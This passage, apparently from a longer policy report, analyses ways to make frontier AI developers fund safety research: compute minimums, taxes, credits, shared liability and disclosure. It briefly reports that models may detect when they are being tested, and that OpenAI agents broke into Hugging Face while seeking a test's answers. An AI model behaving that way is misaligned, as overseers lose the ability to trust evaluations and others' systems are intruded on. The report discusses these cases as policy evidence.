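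Congress could also override parts of Becker's bill. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's draft federal bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Depending on the draft's wording, that might include the reporting and verification duties in Becker's bill. Spending is not on that list, so California could still require a minimum share but have no power to check that developers met it.

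### A share of profits, of hours or of the research budget

In 2023, before Becker's proposal, Elizabeth Seger and co-authors suggested that AI labs agree among themselves to commit a percentage of their profits or research hours to safety. This would not require legislation.

A required share of profits would have raised nothing from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI in 2026, since according to Ramzanali none of them made a profit. A required share of research hours could apply from the start, because companies employ researchers before they make a profit. But researchers achieve much less without chips to run experiments on, and a company could meet the target by hiring safety staff while giving most of its chips to other teams. Hours will also become harder to count if AIs take over more of the research, as Kokotajlo told senators the companies intend. Someone would have to decide whether to count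 each copy of a model as a researcher, count all the copies as one, or leave them out.

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for a much larger effort. They wanted at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University.

Gan reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute goes to safety. A third would be more than five times that share. The comparison is rough, because compute is only part of a research budget and Anthropic based its estimate on best-effort labels for a single week. "Ethical use" also covers more than preventing serious harm, so a company could get closer to a third by counting work on whether its model treats job applicants fairly, for example. That work may be worthwhile, but it would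 not help anyone keep control of a more capable model.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI made the best-known promise of a minimum share. In July 2023, as Gan recounts, it said it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to superintelligence alignment over four years. This means getting AI systems far more capable than people to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team it set up to do this, called Superalignment.

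OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20 percent.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the team's share of the company's compute would have shrunk as the company grew, because the pledge covered 20 percent of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and nothing it acquired later. Anthropic's spending gives a rough idea of how fast a developer can grow. According to Gan, Anthropic spent $1.39 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025 and $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026, which amounts to doubling every six months. This is a fast case, since Anthropic was among the fastest-growing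 developers. Spending is also not the same as computing power.

| Time since the pledge | Share left if compute doubles every year | Share left if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% |
| 1 year | 10% | 5% |
| 2 years | 5% | 1.25% |
| 4 years | 1.25% | 0.08% |

Safety would get about 3.7 percent of all the computing over the four years in the slower case and less than half a percent in the faster one. Someone who read "20 percent" in the announcement could easily have expected 20 percent of that total.

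"Over four years" is also ambiguous. It might mean a fifth of those machines for the whole period, or a fixed amount of computing that OpenAI could provide at any pace. On the second reading, OpenAI could give the team very little in the first year and still claim to be keeping its promise.

A law could avoid both problems by requiring developers to give safety work a minimum share of the compute they use each quarter. If a developer's compute doubled every six months, the compute of a safety team with a constant 5 percent share would double too. California may soon collect the necessary figures, because Newsom's panel wants companies to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, according to Wiblin. The proposal singles out compute for AIs that do AI research, but the same report could easily include compute for safety.

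Developers do not necessarily keep their accounts this way. Gan notes that Anthropic, in the filing for its share sale, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says it assesses that pool as a whole rather than by individual workload. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September also sets no amount of compute for safety research.

### Reserving compute for safety and for customers

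The AI Futures Project proposes a law dividing up all of a developer's compute. In its example, at least 70 percent would go to serving outside customers, and at least 25 percent would go to safety research that the developer publishes or to outside safety nonprofits. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research.

These minimums are so strict because the AI Futures Project wants to slow the development of more capable models as well as fund safety work. The customer minimum lets companies keep earning money in the meantime. Without it, a developer could meet the safety minimum and put the other three-quarters of its chips into capability research. Under both minimums, a developer would need five chips on safety research and 14 serving customers for every chip on capability research.

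Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how large a change this would be. Gan, citing the share-sale filing, reports that computing for paying customers made up at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Anthropic would have to raise that share to 70 percent, though the minimum might also count free users, whom the 27 percent excludes. Safety's share is 6 percent of research compute, and therefore less than 6 percent of all compute, so a 25 percent minimum would require more than four times as much.

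The AI Futures Project would therefore start lower, with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, which would do little harm even if all of it effectively went to capability research. Regulators would adjust the rules until the compute seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress, and then raise the minimum. The group is confident that aggressive limits make sense once AI can do all of a company's software engineering, which its members' median estimates place between 2027 and 2030. It recommends a trial now, with a minimum of 5 to 20 percent. At 5 percent, Anthropic might hardly have to expand its safety research, though it would have to publish more of it.

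The AI Futures Project hopes to avoid arguments over which research counts as safety by requiring companies to publish the results. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and then have to share what it learned with its competitors. Friedman argued that companies underinvest in safety partly because rivals can copy the results, but under this proposal the same copying would discourage companies from diverting safety compute to capability research.

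By default, developers would publish the results and code from all work on the reserved compute. With prior approval, they could withhold some code, such as code that would reveal how a model is built. A safety researcher who wanted to withhold more could appeal to outside auditors, who would see the full records and make sure any capability progress was disclosed.

The most useful safety experiments may involve the company's newest models and methods. If running such an experiment means publishing the code, the company may prefer to experiment on something older and less relevant. The AI Futures Project is unsure how much secrecy to allow. It considers another version competitive with its own, in which the research stays private and auditors check that it is safety work and estimate how much the company gained from any capability insights.

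The customer minimum has loopholes too. A developer could sell computing to an outside firm, have that firm use it to produce training data, and then buy the data. The chips would count as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, and that auditors check whether they comply.

A deeper problem, the group concedes, is that any constant percentage provides most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The time would be more useful later, when rushing is more dangerous and more capable AIs could help with the safety research. The AI Futures Project would therefore prefer a limit on each company's assessed risk, if a government could run one competently.

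IFP, a think tank, proposes a conditional rule instead. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have an incentive to move resources from that research into safety or into spreading existing AI more widely. Such a rule would cost a company nothing while the risk was low. But hiring safety teams and running their experiments takes time, so a company that began only at the threshold would start late. With a small standing minimum, it would already have the staff and machines.

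Gan's model offers some support for fixing the percentage early. In it, a constant share chosen before anyone knows how effective safety research is performs nearly as well as one chosen afterwards, unless the safety work also makes AI systems more capable.

### What 10 percent would come to

Two invented firms show how much the required safety spending depends on whether the minimum is a share of profits, budgets or compute. The first is the loss-making developer from the earlier example, with revenue of $40 billion, a research budget of $25 billion and a loss of $5 billion. Suppose it spends $18 billion of its research budget on compute, and another $10 billion on compute to serve customers. The second firm has the same revenue and the same costs outside research, but spends only $10 billion on research, including $7 billion on compute, so it makes a profit of $10 billion.

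| 10 percent of | Loss-making firm | Profitable firm |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Nothing | $1 billion |
| Revenue | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Research spending | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |
| All compute | $2.8 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Research compute | $1.8 billion | $0.7 billion |

A share of profit would put the whole duty on the firm that does less research. The other firm does two and a half times as much, and presumably creates more new risk, but would owe nothing. The duty would also make capability research slightly cheaper for the profitable firm. If that firm spent another $1 billion on capability research, its profit would fall by $1 billion and its safety duty by $100 million, so the extra research would cost it a net $900 million.

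If the minimum is a share of revenue, both firms must spend the same $4 billion on safety because they have equal sales. That is 16 percent of the first firm's research budget but 40 percent of the second's, so the rule is a heavier burden on the firm that does less research.

A minimum share of research spending works best on these figures. The first firm owes two and a half times as much as the second, in proportion to its research spending. Under a 10 percent minimum, a firm that adds $9 billion of capability research must also add $1 billion of safety research, which raises the cost of capability research by about 11 percent. The one-third minimum that Bengio and his colleagues wanted would raise it by 50 percent. If the first firm doubled its research budget, the amount it owes under the 10 percent minimum would rise from $2.5 billion to $5 billion. It would stay at $2.5 billion under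 a promise like OpenAI's, which was tied to the budget on the day it was made.

The compute figures in the table show the value of the machine time that safety researchers would receive instead of cash. Researchers might well prefer machine time, since Anthropic's filing, according to Gan, says that demand for compute has historically exceeded available capacity.

Compute is also harder to disguise than spending. If the minimum is a share of the research budget, a firm can reduce its required safety spending by moving engineers from "research" to "product development" in its accounts. Wiblin warns of similar relabelling under California's proposed cap on AI-run research. Gan cites work showing that outsiders can detect and measure compute, and that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. But it is much harder to tell from outside whether the training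 is meant to make a model safer or more capable.

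## The case against a mandate

A developer could spend what the law required on safety research and still release a dangerous model. The public cares whether the model helps someone build a weapon or breaks into a hospital's computers, and a spending requirement affects those harms only indirectly. A critic can therefore argue that the law should address them directly, through compulsory tests, limits on release or liability for damage.

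### Rules on spending and rules on harm

Suppose a law requires AI developers to spend at least 10 percent of their research budgets on safety, and two developers each have a budget of $25 billion. One spends $1 billion on safety and finds a cheap way to stop its model from helping with biological weapons. The other spends $2.5 billion on safety projects that fail. Only the first developer has broken the law, even though its safety work succeeded. If the law instead required both models to pass a test of whether they help with biological weapons, only the first developer could release its model, however little it had spent on safety.

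The main federal safety proposals of 2026 rely on tests, audits and emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senators have also discussed a "duty of care". The secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

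Leading developers support federal safety rules. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote in September that the company wanted to work with Congress on them, Semafor reported. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of a disaster with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or with losses above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the government would have to persuade a federal judge, Baker Botts reports. A developer whose models never met this high bar for blocking could spend nothing on safety research.

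Rules on harm also need a reliable way to measure danger. Anthropic's share sale prospectus says that models may detect when the company is testing them, which is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, adds in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can appear to have made its model safer when it has only made it more capable. Reuters could not establish what the senators would count as "reasonable" steps.

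Better tests have to come from research, and a developer has little reason to pay for research that its competitors will use too. A spending minimum could fund it. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would also have come too late to prevent OpenAI's agents from breaking into the AI company Hugging Face, which they did while looking for the answers to a test. These are good reasons to have a minimum as well as rules on harm, but not to rely on a minimum alone.

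### The effect on investment

Another objection to taxes and pledges that take part of the gains from AI is that investors will put in less money if they can keep less of the return. A commenter on an online summary of the Windfall Clause gave the example of a moderately risky project that earns 20 percent a year before tax. The commenter calculated that after a corporate tax of about 25 percent and the Clause's top rate of 50 percent, investors would keep only 5 percent, which is almost certainly too little to make the project worthwhile.

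How much the company keeps depends on whether it pays tax on the money it gives away. The commenter assumed that it does. In that case the two rates add up to 75 percent. Tax takes 5 of the 20 points, the Clause takes 10, and 5 remain. If the company can deduct the whole donation, the Clause takes 10 points, tax takes a quarter of the other 10, and 7.5 remain. In America, though, a company paying the top rate would exceed the 10 percent limit on deductible gifts. It would keep about 5.5 points, so the commenter's figure is closer.

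The example has a bigger problem, because the 50 percent rate applies only to profit above a tenth of the world's output. The same project would do much better in a smaller company:

| Company's profit as a share of world output | Return left if the donation is deductible | Return left if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 15% | 15% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 14.85% | 14.8% |
| 1% to 10% | 12% | 11% |
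| Above 10% | 7.5% | 5% |

Almost every company would be in the top row, where companies owe nothing under the Clause. But the commenter also argued that a company might sign while the payments looked remote, then lose much of its reason to invest once it became enormous. This criticism is fair because the Clause's rates depend on a company's total profit, so a giant company would owe half the return even on a project that barely covered its cost of capital.

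A tax on profit above a benchmark return would avoid that. If the benchmark were 10 percent and the tax rate 50 percent, the project earning 20 percent would pay 5 percentage points of its return and keep 15 before ordinary tax, while a project earning 10 percent would pay nothing. Lawmakers would still have to choose a benchmark that allowed for risk and earlier losses.

The commenter also relied on a well-known result in economics, named after Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, that the best long-run tax on investment income is zero, because the cost of such a tax compounds. At 10 percent a year, $100 grows to about $1,745 in 30 years, but at 5 percent it grows to only $432. A tax that halves the yearly return therefore removes three-quarters of the final sum. People save less, companies buy less equipment, and wages end up lower. But the argument is about taxing ordinary returns, and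 it applies much less to a tax on gains beyond what investors needed. One of the Clause's designers agreed that it would discourage some innovation, but replied that the benefits were probably worth it.

Free-market writers have made similar objections to the taxes proposed in 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) argues that Sanders' 50 percent stock levy would probably lower the value of the companies whose shares were meant to fill his fund. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the bill was "the most hideous form of crony capitalism". City Journal's *Elizabeth Warren’s AI Tax Mistake* (2026) argues for encouraging the spread of AI instead of taxing the infrastructure it needs. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, warns against designing taxes for "outlandish" scenarios. He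 would rather shift taxation towards consumption and reform unemployment insurance, which he thinks would be sensible however AI develops.

Some of the investment that these writers want to protect exists because of the tax system. Ramzanali points out that favourable tax rules already help to fund the AI boom, so a new tax might partly cancel an existing subsidy. The design of the tax matters too. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish AI services that people use for their own sake from AI that serves as productive capital. A tax on a household's chatbot subscription does not make it more expensive to develop a drug, but a tax on the AI that a drug company uses does. Greg Casar's token tax would apply to both. (Anton Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

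Less investment might also have some benefit. WLRN reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. If more spending on frontier models makes a catastrophe more likely, an estimate of a tax's costs should also count the risk it avoids. But a profit tax is a crude way to slow dangerous work, because it discourages harmless products just as much.

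The investment objection is weaker against a minimum for safety research, because the company keeps the money and chooses the projects. In the earlier example, a 10 percent minimum raised the cost of capability research by about 11 percent, but the increase would be smaller for a developer that already spent money on safety.

### Losing money and companies to rivals

A company that gives up some of its profit has less to offer investors than a rival that doesn't. *The Windfall Clause*, by O'Keefe and colleagues, lists competitiveness among the qualities that a good formula should have, because otherwise companies that refused to sign might overtake those that did.

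One suggested remedy was to let a company pledge shares instead of cash. It could still raise money by issuing new shares with a stronger claim on the profits than the pledged shares. One commenter, a former equity analyst, objected that this hardly changes the cost to other shareholders, because a company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling $1 billion of stock, and one that owes stock can buy the same amount back.

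New investors would be better off if the Clause covered only the shares that existed when the company signed, but the pledge would then shrink as the company issued more shares. If a company signed with 80 shares and later had 800, the top rate would fall from 50 percent of its profit to 5 percent. One of the Clause's designers later suggested issuing a special class of shares at signing, nearly worthless unless the company became enormously profitable, and putting them in a trust. That would preserve the pledge, but new investors would still share the largest gains with the trust.

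A law that binds every developer in a country puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others. Anthropic seems to want any slowdown to apply to all developers too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the company's prospectus as saying that it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

Foreign competition is a harder problem for a mandate. Senator Mike Rounds, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, said of AI, "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere." He would rather have the decisions made in America than in China, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). President Trump wrote in September that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

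How easily a company could avoid a mandate depends on what the law covers. A tax on sales to Americans would reach a developer wherever it did its research, but a rule that a minimum share of research done in California go to safety would give it a reason to move some research out of the state. Wiblin argues that companies could not move all their researchers out within months, and that California can, with some limits, regulate companies that do business there. This argument is persuasive if the dangerous period is very close, but moving would be much easier over five or ten years.

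The delay from a modest minimum might also be short. Suppose a developer's research budget doubles every six months, as Anthropic's spending on compute recently did. If it moved 10 percent of the budget from capability research to safety, its capability spending would return to its old level in less than a month. If it moved a third, that would take about three and a half months. A lead over a rival could be shorter than that, so a minimum that large would be much harder to defend without an agreement that covered foreign developers.

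### Revenue as the source of safety money

Developers also have a more sympathetic argument against giving up revenue: they need it to pay for safety work. Frontier research is expensive, and people who want to study the most capable models need someone to build them. Anthropic comes close to making this argument in its prospectus. The company contends that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. It calls safety work "resource-intensive", says the returns are unclear, and says it must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety, the Hindustan Times reports.

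A mandate could therefore reduce safety research, but only if it cut sales by a lot. Anthropic estimates that it gives 6 percent of its research compute to safety. At that rate, if growth adds $1 billion of research compute, $60 million goes to safety and $940 million to everything else. A developer with $10 billion of research compute would spend $600 million of it on safety. Under a 10 percent minimum, it would spend the same amount on safety even if its research compute fell to $6 billion.

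Anthropic does not seem short of cash either. thezvi calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), it has agreements for up to $807 billion of computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade. It therefore could not spend the whole reserve on safety, but a lack of money does not easily explain why the share was only 6 percent.

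Anthropic tells investors that safety has to compete with chips and salaries for limited funds. If so, safety may lose out whenever a commercial project looks more urgent. A required minimum for safety spending would protect it. Without one, the public has to trust that revenue will serve the mission, and Anthropic does not promise that it will. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes the prospectus: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

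Anthropic's attitude to taxes is similarly mixed. Its prospectus lists AI-specific taxes among the risks to its business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). But Amodei has urged billionaires to support a well-designed tax, arguing that they will otherwise get "a bad version designed by a mob".

### Tax credits and extra deductions

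A government could pay developers to do more safety research instead of ordering them to. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25 percent credit against a company's tax bill. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on safety and security research than in the previous year, publish its findings (redacted where necessary), and keep a public policy on how it manages risk. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

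Suppose a developer raises its safety spending from $1 billion to $1.4 billion. If the credit applies only to the increase, it is worth $100 million. If it applies to all the spending once the total has risen, it is worth $350 million. The proposal does not specify which version applies. The cheaper one would reward developers for letting their spending rise and fall. A developer that stayed at $1.4 billion would get nothing the next year, while one that alternated between $1 billion and $1.8 billion would collect $200 million every other year for the same average spending. Measuring increases from a fixed starting year would prevent this.

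A forum post, *Tax incentives for AI safety*, considers an extra deduction instead. A company can already deduct a safety researcher's salary from its taxable profit, which saves it 21 cents per dollar of salary at the federal rate of 21 percent. An extra 50 percent deduction would let it deduct another 50 cents per dollar, saving a further 10.5 cents. The post's author doubted that the idea was promising.

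For $100 million of additional safety spending, the incentives would be worth this much on top of the ordinary deduction:

| Incentive | Profitable developer | Loss-making developer, this year |
|---|---|---|
| Extra 50% deduction | $10.5 million | Nothing |
| 25% credit, not refundable | $25 million | Nothing |
| 25% credit, refundable | $25 million | $25 million |

A refundable credit pays out in cash when a company owes no tax. Without one, a loss-making developer has to wait until it owes tax to benefit, if the law lets it carry the benefit forward. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a saving of 10.5 cents that arrives in five years is worth about 6.5 cents now. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, so an extra deduction would probably have helped it little at the time.

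Credits of this size are too small to correct companies' underinvestment in safety. A 25 percent credit would cut the cost of the $1 billion safety measure in the earlier example to $750 million, and the company would still refuse, because the measure was worth only $100 million to it. The government would have to pay at least 90 percent of the cost. Under a spending minimum, the company must spend the money on safety anyway, so funding this measure would take money from other safety projects rather than further reduce its profit.

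Arbel thinks a credit could still change which project a research director funds next. His model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded drug companies for working on rare diseases when they had plenty of money but were spending it elsewhere. He sees the same problem at OpenAI, which he says gave its safety team 1 to 2 percent of its compute after promising 20 percent. A credit would probably work best for projects a developer already considered nearly worthwhile. It would also tempt companies to relabel existing work as safety research.

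Some opponents of AI taxes also oppose tax credits. The director of tax policy studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in Al-Ittihad's *ضرائب الذكاء الاصطناعي.. خرافة «اليسار»* that governments should neither tax AI nor subsidise it. He would let companies deduct their investments immediately but abolish tax credits for energy projects and data-centre components.

Arbel prefers incentives partly because he saw little support in Washington for mandates when he wrote in April 2026. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats that November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities give mandates a better chance but are too small to override a veto, and Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. Credits may therefore remain easier to pass until 2029.

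### Contracts, certificates and prizes

Government purchasing is another way to reward safer developers. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would give them priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. Customers could also get a tax credit, perhaps 10 percent of what they paid, for using AI with a safety certificate. A foreign developer that wanted American customers would have a reason to seek the certificate, whereas an American minimum for safety research spending might not apply to it.

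These rewards work only if someone can tell which systems are safer, so they share the main weakness of compulsory tests. A developer could also decide that being first to market is worth more than the rewards.

Arbel hopes prestige would help, and suggests a presidential medal for the best safety research. He cites a workplace-safety programme whose members get little more than a flag and a public listing, and have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages. But careful companies are more likely to join, so the figure does not show how much the programme reduced injuries.

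### Shared liability

Friedman proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not cover the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Each would owe a share based on how risky it was, which a formula might estimate from its compute, model size and AI revenue. American states have a similar system for insurers, in which the others contribute when one becomes insolvent.

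Suppose there are five equally risky developers, each worth $1 trillion, and one causes $3 trillion of damage. It pays $1 trillion and goes bankrupt, and the other four pay $500 billion each. This gives every developer a reason to watch the others and to share anything that makes their models safer. Friedman expects them to agree on joint safety standards and audits, perhaps with an exemption from competition law.

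Shared liability could make it worthwhile for the five developers to buy the $1 billion safety measure together. If all five adopt it, each one's chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe falls by 1 in 10,000. Under ordinary liability, that saves each developer an expected $100 million, or $500 million for the five together, so the measure isn't worth buying even if they split the cost. Under shared liability, a catastrophe caused by any one of them would cost the group $5 trillion, so the measure is worth $2.5 billion to them jointly.

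A developer might take more risks if its competitors have to help pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the developer pay everything it can before its competitors pay anything, so that it has as much to lose as it does now. But he warns that bankruptcy might interrupt important safety work or deliver the developer's staff and technology to a less careful owner. The law could instead make the competitors pay earlier and treat their money as a loan that the developer must repay.

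Shared liability also leaves developers free to decide how much to spend on safety and what to spend it on, so it could plausibly be combined with a minimum spending requirement. The requirement would guarantee a budget, and liability would give developers a financial reason to spend it on research that works.

Friedman concedes that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable. His suggested formula uses compute, model size and revenue, which mostly measure how big a developer is, so a careful company and a reckless one of the same size would owe the same amount. To reward care, the formula would need a trustworthy measure of safety. The other four developers might also be unable to pay, since a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt one developer could destroy much of their value too.

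## Disclosing safety spending and checking what counts

A government that wants AI developers to spend more on safety would first want to know what they spend now, but for the most part it can't find out. A legislature could require developers to disclose this spending without agreeing on how much is enough.

### The case for disclosure alone

Disclosure takes developers little work because they already have most of the records. They know what they pay researchers and cloud suppliers, and which teams use which chips. Anthropic calculated what share of its research compute went to safety during one week in July 2026, though no law required it to. But setting a minimum requires somebody to pick a percentage, and anyone who picked 10 percent in late 2026 would have been guessing whether that was double or half what most developers did. A couple of years of comparable figures would provide a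 basis for choosing the percentage.

Publishing figures regularly would also make promises easier to enforce. Quarterly figures might have shown by autumn 2023 that OpenAI was not giving its safety team the compute it had promised.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, argue that outsiders can check later claims against a published record. They think developers may also improve their practices when a competitor is visibly doing better, and they cite research that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit.

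Publication could also lead a developer that spends 12 percent to cut back when it discovers that its rivals spend 3 percent. And it doesn't change the basic incentive unless customers, investors or staff punish low spenders. Otherwise, the $1 billion safety measure in the earlier example is still worth $100 million to the company. Staff may be the most likely to apply that pressure. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A reliable figure for safety spending could help researchers choose between employers.

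### What developers publish now

The most detailed disclosure so far is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 blog post. It covers how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and how the company divides its compute. In the post, Anthropic estimates that safety accounts for 6 percent of its research compute. For research that AI carried out, the share was 12 percent, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

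Anthropic called these figures conservative because it classed work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. If, for example, another 10 percent of the compute served both aims equally, counting half of it as safety work would raise the safety share from 6 percent to 11 percent, and counting all of it would raise the share to 16 percent.

On the first day of press coverage, Ghaffary misreported the definition, describing the same 6 to 12 percent as the share of Anthropic's computing resources that went to "safety monitoring". Monitoring is only one kind of safety work, and research uses only part of Anthropic's computing resources. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026.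 If the July week was typical, and if Anthropic's "AI research" covers roughly the same work as that estimate, safety got about 4 percent of all its compute, or about $360 million over the six months.

Safety's share of compute may also differ from its share of spending. Anthropic's research and development cost $9.74 billion in that half-year, according to a chart caption published alongside Buntz (2026), *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*. Up to $3.8 billion of that went to salaries and other costs besides compute. If safety teams got 6 percent of the compute but 15 percent of the rest, because they employ many people and run smaller experiments, safety would account for 9.5 percent of the research budget. Anthropic's three measurements don't include safety staff or safety spending, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers.

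Other definitions of research change the share again. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, uses "AI R&D" to mean work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, which would exclude most safety research. If a developer spent a third of its research budget on safety and the rest on capabilities, its safety spending would equal 50 percent of its "AI R&D" spending.

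OpenAI's finances are harder to see. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, says that the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts public and that the Financial Times verified them. The headline figures, costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion, do not show how much OpenAI spent on safety. Soni reports that OpenAI has said it will regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. Those reports may well be more useful to the public than a spending figure, but they would not show how much OpenAI was spending to prevent further incidents.

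Independent estimates can show how much compute a developer uses in total, but not what share goes to safety. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research group Epoch AI estimates the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI use for research and development and for running models. It has no separate category for safety research. In Gan's model, 5 percent of compute goes to safety, which looks close to Anthropic's figure, but Gan chose that number as the starting point of a scenario, and it is a share of all compute.

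### What the prospectus and the laws require

A prospectus would be a natural place to disclose safety spending, since investors are deciding whether to trust the company with their money. Anthropic's October 2026 filing shows what the company earned, what it spent on compute and how much it owed Amazon, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. But an earlier draft, which Reuters reviewed, did not disclose what Anthropic had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The October version seems to omit it too. Tom's Hardware lists its three main costs as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, with no separate line for safety.

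This gap is strange for Anthropic, which describes itself in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as a public benefit corporation that must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. An investor cannot tell what that balance costs from a single line for research spending. thezvi reads the filing as playing down how much Anthropic would give up for safety, and a company selling shares has a reason to do that.

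Some of the cost of safety would not appear as safety spending. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed in the filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. A delay like that can cost far more in lost sales than a year of safety salaries. But a developer that hired a large safety team and never delayed anything would look better on a spending table.

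Current laws focus on risks and precautions. According to Charnock and colleagues, the risk assessments required by California's SB 53 also cover models that developers use internally, with summaries due every quarter. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer's report on a model must describe how people have used it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Charnock and colleagues also list New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, among the laws that require developers to satisfy regulators that they are managing catastrophic risks. None of the duties they describe requires a developer to disclose what it spends on safety or to spend a minimum amount. Becker's bill would go further by requiring public reports on safety investments.

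Charnock and colleagues would have developers disclose which safeguards protect the models they use internally, how they stress-tested those safeguards, and how much human review the models' work gets. They don't ask for spending figures. Their disclosures would be more useful than a budget for judging whether one model is safe, but less useful to a legislator deciding what percentage developers must spend on safety.

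### Work that is hard to classify

Training a model to follow instructions is probably the most expensive of the doubtful cases. Usually, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described this in 2023 as a standard technique for improving AI and making it safer. Schuett and colleagues would also count it as safety work. A powerful model that ignores its instructions is dangerous, but it is also a bad product, and customers would pay to fix it even if nobody worried about AI safety. Anthropic's rule for mixed work would put much of this training under capability. More detailed accounts would help only up to a point. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that "post-training", the refinement of a model after its main training, can improve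 its reasoning or stop it from responding maliciously, so a single line for post-training would mix capability and safety spending.

Security against theft has a stronger claim to count as safety spending, because a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation would count it, since its proposed tax credit covers both safety and security research. But a frontier model is worth billions of dollars to its developer, who would protect it from competitors even if it were harmless. Business customers who send the developer confidential documents also want good security.

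Misuse filters check what users ask and what the model answers, and block help with, say, a biological weapon. A regulator worried about terrorism would count them as safety spending. Anthropic tells investors that it has strict guardrails and "trusted access programs" to block misuse, Hindustan Times reports. These measures also have commercial value. A bank doesn't want its customer-service chatbot explaining how to launder money, and vetting users can let a developer sell a model that it would otherwise have to withhold. A filter also runs on every request, so its running costs rise with sales, and a developer could double its "safety spending" by doubling its customers, without learning anything new about safety.

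A test run before release can serve both safety and sales. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report their internal models' scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and programming, because a sudden jump could be a sign that AI is starting to automate its own development. Developers already publish such scores when they release a model, and customers choosing a programming assistant want to see them. The cost of running these tests could therefore be classified as either safety spending or product testing. One reasonable rule would be to count a test as safety spending only if a bad result could delay or change the release.

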